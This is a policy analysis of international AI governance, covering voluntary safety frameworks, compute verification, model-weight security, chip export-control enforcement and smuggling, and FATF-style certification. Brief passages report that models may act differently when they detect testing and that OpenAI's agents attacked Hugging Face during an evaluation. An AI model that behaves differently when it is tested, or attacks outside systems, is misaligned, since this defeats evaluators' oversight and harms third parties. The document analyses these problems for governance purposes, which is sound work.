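Supporters of voluntary texts argue that they help prepare for later laws, because companies can try out a practice and governments can learn what is feasible before legislators require it. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul are the best example. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to write such a framework and gives them a way to show compliance with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

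The California law turns a company's promise into a legal duty, but the company writes the promise itself and can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. A company could therefore drop a pledge to pause without breaking the law. The EU code goes further, because signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

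Audits and procurement could also make voluntary promises more binding. Auditors can check a company against its published commitments. A health ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had supplied independent test results in the format envisaged at Paris. But large customers do not always want stricter conditions, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, so procurement can also reward developers for lowering their standards.

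Sceptics reply that companies comply with voluntary texts only while doing so is easy. Publishing a framework is easy, and 12 companies did so, but almost none specified when it would pause. Anthropic had made a firmer promise but withdrew it because of competition. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, made a related criticism of the Call in September, saying that negotiating a global agreement would take years while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

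Spielkamp's proposal would be faster because it requires no new international text. But existing hacking laws usually depend on intent, and prosecutors might struggle to prove that an executive intended an AI agent to break into another company. Governments could also pursue both approaches, since the Call does not prevent them from enforcing current law. His criticism is strongest if leaders use the search for a new institution as a reason to delay enforcement.

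The record so far backs the sceptics on promises to stop and the supporters on promises to disclose. Legislators have copied the Seoul commitments' documentation requirements into law but have mostly left companies to decide whether to stop. Companies also seem more willing to cooperate with a voluntary procedure when a government can impose something worse, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 after the June order against Anthropic suggests.

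### How little the promises cover access

Most of these commitments govern how developers build, test and oversee models, and they place very few limits on who may use them. The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments ask companies to protect unreleased model weights from theft, but this does not restrict who can buy access to a model. The Call has no equivalent of an export licence or a list of approved users. In Paris, developers agreed to give "particular focus" to dangerous misuse when evaluating models, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not promise to verify customers' identities or refuse particular buyers.

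The commitments are a poor substitute for export controls, but promises to install shutdown mechanisms or report incidents apply when a developer loses control of its own model, a case export controls don't cover.

Governments could connect the two approaches by agreeing on shared tests and on a result that would limit a model to verified customers until its safeguards improved. The Paris signatories have promised to work on the tests, but they have not said what should happen if a model shows dangerous capabilities.

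## How could anyone check that the rules are kept?

Checking a promise about AI requires independent access to data centres, records or staff. Some treaties give inspectors a legal right to this kind of access, but under most non-treaty instruments, governments have to rely on what others report and on their own intelligence. Some rules are also easier to check than others. Outsiders can probably spot a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, but they are very unlikely to spot someone running a stolen copy of such a model.

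### Treaty inspectors and their substitutes

States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors visit to compare the records with what is there. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the agency combines these visits with remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. But it cannot punish a state, and its board can only refer the state to the UN Security Council, as Wasil and colleagues explain.

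A right to inspect declared sites is not enough if a state has secret ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991 partly because it relied on routine visits to facilities, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The agency later began to weigh a much broader range of information about each state.

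The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also makes routine inspections, and any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, although it can cover equipment or limit entry to some rooms to protect unrelated secrets. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

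Non-treaty instruments rely on weaker checks. Governments report on their own laws to the 1540 Committee, whose 56 per cent implementation figure rests largely on those reports. Members of supplier groups can question one another at meetings, and they share notices of refused exports. These notices can expose a buyer who tries one country after another, but not a sale that a member keeps quiet about. Much of the remaining evidence comes from national intelligence agencies, which tracked the centrifuge parts on their way to Libya. Agencies can gather intelligence without the target's permission, but a government may be unwilling to reveal its sources, leaving other states to take its conclusions on trust.

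### Consent, and the exception of Iraq

A foreign inspector has no right by default to enter a data centre. The host state can grant that right by treaty and pass a law requiring companies to admit inspectors, or a company can grant it by contract. Even the 2015 Iran deal, which was not a treaty, relied for its inspections on the IAEA, an agency created by treaty.

Exporting governments can also make inspection a condition of chip sales. Avellar and Grunewald note that the United States already requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The buyer then has a reason to cooperate for as long as it wants more chips.

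States can stop allowing inspections even after agreeing to them by treaty. In August 2022, Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons. Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to check that the other did.

Iraq is the main case in which the Security Council imposed inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Council used Chapter VII to make disarmament under international supervision a condition of the ceasefire. UN inspectors searched sites, destroyed weapons and installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. Iraq had formally accepted the terms but repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, who left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes.

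The Security Council could in principle order inspections of data centres, as it ordered weapons inspections in Iraq. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions, whereas the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own companies.

### Has a developer declared its large training runs?

If governments required developers to declare every training run above a certain size, inspectors would have to confirm that the declared runs were as described and search for undeclared ones. At present, regulators mostly rely on what developers report. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check reported figures for training computation.

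Researchers have proposed many methods. The ratings below follow Ansari, except the rating for network monitoring, which follows *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each advanced chip and where it should be | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Remote location check | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner claims | Needs engineering for software versions |
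| Power monitoring | Whether a site uses enough electricity for large-scale computing | Usable now for rough detection |
| On-site audit | Whether the listed chips are present | Usable now, given access |
| Network monitoring | Whether the data moving between chips fits the declared work | Needs research; a determined state could probably evade it |
| Metering inside chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research, then years to spread |

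A registry would work best for new chips, because very few companies can make them. Older chips are harder to trace. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates that manufacturers have produced 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The paper suggests that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

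A trusted server can check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. Researchers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. The owner might still fool the system by extracting the chip's secret key or taking control of a server. The check also does not work while a chip is in a crate.

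In-person audits are simpler, but suppliers can stage them. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with real-looking labels and serial numbers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works. They also suggest choosing chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy, a deadline that would be difficult to meet if the chips were already in China.

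Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to learn what the chips are being used for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's link to the outside world rather than each chip inside. Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared job and see whether they got the same result. That would require a computing site that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

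Scher and Thiergart think a cheaper option is to restrict how fast each group of chips can exchange data with the outside. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but a slow link to everything else. It could still answer users' questions, but it would be of little use in a large training run, which needs chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need physical access to set this up, but would not need to see the company's code.

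Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the verification methods closest to ready, since they need no new technology. It is uncertain how well they would work, because a state could choose loyal staff for a secret project and punish anyone who talked.

A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require continuous checks at declared data centres. If inspectors could not rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch off the chips. Companies would find this intrusive, but US law already imposes a similar rule on meat producers, who cannot slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are present.

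### Why training is easier to detect than use

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned US rule on model weights. It uses 30,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together, the chips perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

If each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws 42 MW for more than three months.

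Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, mainly because of their cooling equipment. The figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Investigators would then have to work out which data centres were training AI, because electricity use alone does not show whether a data centre is running a training job or something else, such as a climate simulation. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for a well-funded inspectorate to manage.

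Suppose a thief runs a stolen copy of the finished model on one server with eight of the same chips. The server draws about 11 kW, roughly 1/3,750 of the power the training run needed. A larger model might need several servers, but an investigator would still struggle to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container, with cooling units like those on many commercial buildings.

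Training could become harder to detect. A developer might divide the 30,000 chips among six sites, each drawing 7 MW, and link them over long distances. Scher and Thiergart warn that such distributed training could let sites with around 5,000 chips take part in a large run, although coordinating them would be harder. Better algorithms would also help evaders. If a developer could get the same capability with a tenth of the computation, 3,000 chips drawing 4.2 MW would finish in the same 96 days.

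### Are the weights secure?

Security specialists grade defences by the kind of attacker the defences could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises a widely used five-level scale. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 might stop even their top-priority operations.

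An auditor could compare a developer's defences with a published standard and hire a team to try to break in. The standard for the highest security level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is still at an early stage, with a first draft published in March. It is meant to make this level achievable by 2028 or 2029, and it assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to prepare.

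Under the draft, developers would keep the weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no connection to the internet. Two people would have to authorise critical operations. Hardware would also limit how quickly data could leave, so a thief who got past every other defence would still need a long time to copy the weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take almost 12 days to copy. An inspector could measure that limit directly, which is much easier than testing whether employees are trustworthy.

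Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections and that private companies may be unable to vet staff as thoroughly as a government can. They also note that some requirements take years to plan, so a developer could not meet the standard soon after a government demanded it.

Providers that sell remote access also have to send users the model's answers, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in them. The 2025 work on weight theft proposes checking these outputs, with the aim of making a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. But neither this check nor a break-in test can establish that no copy has already been stolen.

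### Do only permitted users get access?

Exporters and banks already carry out "know your customer" checks, confirming who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as established for exports, and independent audits of the checks as relatively established. Auditors could also examine how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer, which is a newer idea. These ratings concern chips and computing power, so the methods may not work equally well for users of an AI model.

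An auditor could pick a random sample of a model provider's accounts, check the customers' identity documents and compare each customer's stated purpose with their requests. If 1% of accounts belong to people who should not have them, and the auditor can recognise every one it samples, checking 300 accounts gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one account in 100,000 is improper, the chance falls to about 0.3%. Such audits can therefore expose a careless provider but are unlikely to find a single attacker.

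Even if every record is correct, a permitted user might share a password or pass on the answers. Auditors would also have to read some customers' requests, which may contain medical or commercial secrets. And they can't check the use of a stolen or open-weight model on someone's own server, because no provider keeps records of it.

### Government institutes and their network

Governments today run checks mainly by testing the models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. The UK AI Security Institute also tests by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand a model. Pre-release testing is also voluntary under the US executive order of June 2026.

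The international network that governments promised at Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get comparable results from the same model. Cooperation can also spare developers repeated tests. Before the network first met, for instance, the UK institute tested Anthropic's then-unreleased Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart.

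The network is useful for developing shared methods, but it has no inspectors, cannot make a company hand over a model, and cannot settle what a test result means. Arms inspectors can take physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, but AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much about a model's behaviour outside the specific settings of a test. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

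Testing before release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught this. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies during development, and hopes to do such work itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

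On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month did not settle what its outside auditors could see.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to publish.

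Under an earlier, separate arrangement, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but a rival government would hardly accept a report with such redactions as proof that a company was keeping an agreement.

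OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. These details come from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026); the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the agreements may satisfy the White House accord, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise.

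Financial ties between evaluators and the companies they assess are another problem. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds.

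Outside evaluators depend on company staff who are willing to talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

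If a company refuses access, the evaluator can leave or, if its contract permits, complain publicly. The Paris signatories' promise to support outside assessment "where appropriate" does not change that. Baker and colleagues point out that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, other states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Governments could write a similar presumption into a chip export licence or a contract for access to a restricted model, which would give the evaluator someone to report the refusal to.

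## What happens when each state enforces the rules itself?

Most non-treaty instruments leave enforcement to national governments, which have to pass a law, pay people to enforce it and be willing to punish their own exporters. An inspector who finds that servers are missing usually cannot arrest anyone. American controls on AI chips are the best available test of this arrangement. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and there is now some evidence of how many have reached China anyway.

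### From rule to prosecution

Suppose a front company in Malaysia orders servers from a Californian manufacturer and plans to send them on to China. The United States can stop the sale only if its law requires a licence. Congress passed the underlying statute in 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. Licensing officers assess the buyer, customs officers can hold the shipment, and the bureau's agents can investigate. Federal prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges, and must prove in court that the exporter knowingly broke the law. A failure at one step can let the servers through or let the smuggler go free.

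CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from port, and transshipment, and identifies 11 tactics that smugglers could use. Once smuggled servers reach Malaysia, American agents have no police powers there and need Malaysian officials to act.

Even the legal basis for a rule can be uncertain. The bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It then issued its November rule on rented chips without waiting for Congress, so a company challenging the rule in court has an obvious argument that the bureau lacked the authority to issue it.

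Many countries have much less of this machinery. *Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early and colleagues, 2011) compared 30 countries statistically and found that a government's capacity to run export controls was important in explaining whether it had them. The sample is too small to fully separate the effect of wealth from the effects of things that come with it, such as sensitive industries and demanding trade partners. The Peddling Peril Index, from the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, covers about 200 countries and territories and scores enforcement separately from legislation. Most earn less than half of the available points.

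Capacity does not explain everything, though. A. Q. Khan's network had used both Malaysia and Dubai, and its exposure in 2004 showed their governments how traffickers were exploiting weak controls, but neither government quickly passed a comprehensive export control law. The United Arab Emirates passed one in August 2007, six months after Washington proposed tighter licensing for countries that let goods through to places like Iran. Malaysia's parliament passed its law in April 2010, days before the prime minister met President Obama. American officials had also been offering training and legal advice. The timing suggests that access to American trade and goodwill motivated these governments more than the danger of trafficking did, and that assistance made it easier to act once they had decided to.

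### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Even the low end of the range is nearly ten times the 30,000 chips in the earlier example of a large training run, although the smuggled chips went to many buyers.

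The researchers estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. For the first estimate, they started with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. About nine-tenths of these come from two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each might sell.

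The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter is detected, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud had found detection rates of 25% and 33%. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The two estimates are compatible, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its grey-market method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

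Prosecutors have brought several large cases. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the largest, the Super Micro case, in March. The three defendants allegedly used a front company in Southeast Asia to buy $2.5 billion of servers, many of which went on to China. One of them, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). Days after the March announcement, officers arrested three people who had allegedly signed false statements that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not going to China (BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*). In October, the Department of Justice announced an arrest in California over more than $300 million of servers (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026)).

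Taiwan has also begun to prosecute chip smuggling. In August 2026, its prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, in connection with 130 servers containing some of the company's most advanced chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This helps because smugglers now risk prosecution by another government. But all these investigations concerned servers that had allegedly already been sold, and convictions do not recover them.

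### Too few agents, or too little will?

Enforcement can fail because an agency lacks staff, because its leaders choose not to act, or because the government changes what it forbids. All three have happened in the United States, and each needs a different remedy.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few people to enforce export controls. It has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, and has asked Congress for 290 more, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), a conservative site's account of reporting in The Atlantic. In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS made 1,840 checks on buyers and their use of American goods in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers posted to embassies and consulates made 88%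 of these checks. If there were a dozen such officers, each made about 135 checks on average, covering every kind of controlled product. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods were shipped.

Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and Commerce and Justice both cite this increase as evidence of vigorous enforcement. However, one $95 million penalty, against the chip-design software company Cadence, made up most of the $108 million in administrative penalties. Department of Justice (2026) also counts 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The effort is real but small compared with the scale of smuggling, if estimates of that scale are roughly right.

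Megaspeed's case looks more like a failure of will. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean police visited it and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The same month, Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. But Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its public list of companies that need special licences, until 23 November 2026. By then, the company was at the centre of a scandal over Alice Huang's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

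Other departments had wanted to act sooner. RedState reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all supported listing Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule.

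Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation, which weakens any argument Commerce could make that it held back to protect the criminal investigation Justice had taken over. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says it obeys the law, and officials told The Straits Times that some of the chip investigations may end without charges (*US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*).

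The problem went beyond one company. Between 9 October 2025 and the listing of Megaspeed, Commerce added no one to the Entity List. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites anonymous former officials who said the department's leaders had ignored their own officers' evidence. These officials may hold grudges, but anyone can confirm the gap in listings in the Federal Register. The gap began three weeks before President Trump and President Xi agreed on a trade truce, in which Washington suspended a rule extending the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries. If officials stopped listing companies to preserve the truce, an unannounced policy was part of the cause.

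The Atlantic also reported that three or four of the bureau's agents at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department said this was temporary and due to threats against him. Losing about 2% of the agents would not explain the smuggling, and nobody has shown that it delayed a particular case. On 20 November, the department's inspector general began a broader review of the department's oversight of AI chips.

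Changes of policy are easier to see. In April 2025, the US Commerce Department started requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits on sales to China. It relented in July. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between the two decisions. Trump went further that December, deciding to allow sales of the more powerful H200. Washington also took 18 months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

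An official who licenses a sale that the president has approved is doing the job correctly, even if the policy is unwise. A government could end smuggling by making every sale legal, so a fall in smuggling does not prove that fewer chips are reaching the people the controls were meant to stop. Hiring more agents would not help with this, because they would have little to enforce.

Sometimes it is unclear which kind of failure occurred. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia replied that Commerce had given permission. If that is true, there was no violation for customs officers to detect.

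### Why the number of suppliers matters

If several states each enforce the same rule, a buyer needs only one of them to fail. Suppose each supplier state has a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year, independently of the others. The figure is only an illustration. The chance that none of *n* suppliers leaks is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That makes the chance of at least one leak about 14% with three suppliers, 64% with 20 and 87% with 40. The chance also rises over time, reaching 79% over ten years even with three suppliers, so a small group gains some time but not permanent control.

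The assumption that suppliers leak independently may be wrong. One network of brokers might buy in several countries at once, or a flaw in widely used security software might expose several developers. Leaks would then tend to happen in the same years. In the extreme case, where all 20 suppliers leak together or not at all, the yearly chance of a leak is only 5%, but any year with a leak has 20 of them.

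Equal risks are also unrealistic, because smugglers look for the weakest country. Suppose 19 of the 20 suppliers each have a 1% risk of a leak and the last has a 40% risk. The chance of at least one leak is about 50%. If the 19 careful states halve their own risk, the overall chance falls only to about 45%. If they instead help the weak state reach their standard, it falls to 18%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since some smugglers would move to the next weakest country.

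Enforcement by each state suits model weights better than chips, because a single theft of weights can be enough to cause harm. With chips, the harm depends on the quantity, and some get past controls every year whatever governments do.

A small number of suppliers is still an advantage, because there are fewer agencies to train and fewer governments to persuade, and each government knows that a leak will probably be traced to it. Belfield sees this advantage in the concentrated AI supply chain. But chips pass through server makers, distributors and data centres after leaving the chip makers, and the alleged diversions in the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases happened at these later stages. The relevant number of suppliers for chips may therefore be closer to 20 or 40 than to three.

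Having few suppliers also makes each one's policy more important. If 20 states sold advanced AI chips and one relaxed its rules, the other 19 could object that it was undercutting them. When the United States relaxes its rules, other states may have no comparable control left to enforce.

### Can outsiders make a state enforce?

Advocates of non-treaty instruments can answer that governments enforce rules when the consequences of not doing so are serious enough. The Emirati and Malaysian laws support this, as does a more recent case. In July 2025, amid reports that Washington was planning chip restrictions on Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export or trans-ship American AI chips.

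That did not satisfy the United States for long, and its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are excepted. The Commerce Department can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The listed governments now have a reason to improve their controls, but they may see the rule as protectionism because the United States is a rival seller and its own companies benefit from the exception.

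The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, applies pressure in a more elaborate way. It issues 40 recommendations on how governments should combat money laundering and terrorist financing, for example by making banks identify their customers. The recommendations are not legally binding, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them, mostly through regional bodies.

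Assessors from other governments read a country's laws, visit it and publish a report. They rate how well its laws match the recommendations and, separately, how well its system achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. A country that does badly gets time to improve. If it does not, FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of reforms to complete. FATF puts the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and asks its members to take countermeasures against them.

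Most of the harm to a grey-listed country comes from banks. A bank with customers there risks a fine from its own regulator for handling illicit money, so it makes extra checks or closes accounts. Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing, which she attributes largely to market pressure.

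Estimates of that pressure vary. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records of international bank payments and found a drop of up to 10% in the number of payments that listed countries received, but no change in the number they sent. The studies measure different things. Listed countries also tend to have other troubles that deter investors, so the larger estimate may include some of those effects despite statistical controls.

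Governments have learned to satisfy the assessors, sometimes without changing much else. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But only 9% were effective at making it clear who really owns companies.

*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) provides more direct evidence. The researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification. Mentioning FATF's standards made no clear difference. Firms in rich countries were less careful than firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure for years. The pressure therefore seems to have had some effect on the tax havens, while the countries applying it gave less attention to their own firms.

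This is the same gap between law and practice as in Resolution 1540's matrix, but FATF at least checks for it. An AI equivalent would need to count refused sales, inspected data centres and prosecutions as well as laws.

### Certifying countries for AI

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed adapting this approach, and similar ones used in aviation and shipping, to civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose regulators met them. It would not normally inspect companies, which would make it harder for rivals to learn trade secrets through inspections. Countries that lacked their own inspectors could ask the organization to monitor firms for them.

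In one version, a certified country would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to account for every chip they bought, a record that investigators lacked in several smuggling cases.

Certified countries would penalize uncertified ones through trade. They would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and models to them. The proposal cites a precedent in aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can then ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues think the organization would not need treaty powers, because states would apply the penalties through their own laws.

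One proposal is to make enforcement a condition of certification. If Thailand lost its certificate, for example, Japan would have to stop selling it chips or risk losing its own. Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political effort, which each government hopes another will make. Under this condition, sparing the rule-breaker would take the effort instead. The weakness, acknowledged in the proposal, is that the departure of one or a few major markets could lead others to leave in turn.

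Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims but that those on trade and finance tended to succeed. This gives only limited support to the scheme, because countries join trade treaties to increase trade, whereas this scheme would make them give up trade for safety.

It is also unclear who would fill the role that banks play in FATF's system. A bank loses little profit by dropping customers in a small, risky country, and it fears its regulator, but a chip maker loses a lot by refusing to supply a large data centre. Governments would have to make refusing cheaper than selling by heavily penalising suppliers that fail to check their customers. The November rule is a step in this direction. Lenders might become the closest equivalent to FATF's banks, since they would not want to finance a data centre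 that could lose its supply of chips. This would work only while buyers had no good alternative to chips from certified countries.

The import ban would be harder to apply. A customs officer can see where an aircraft is registered but cannot tell whether a Brazilian company used an uncertified model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on selling access to uncertified models would be more practical, except for open-weight ones.

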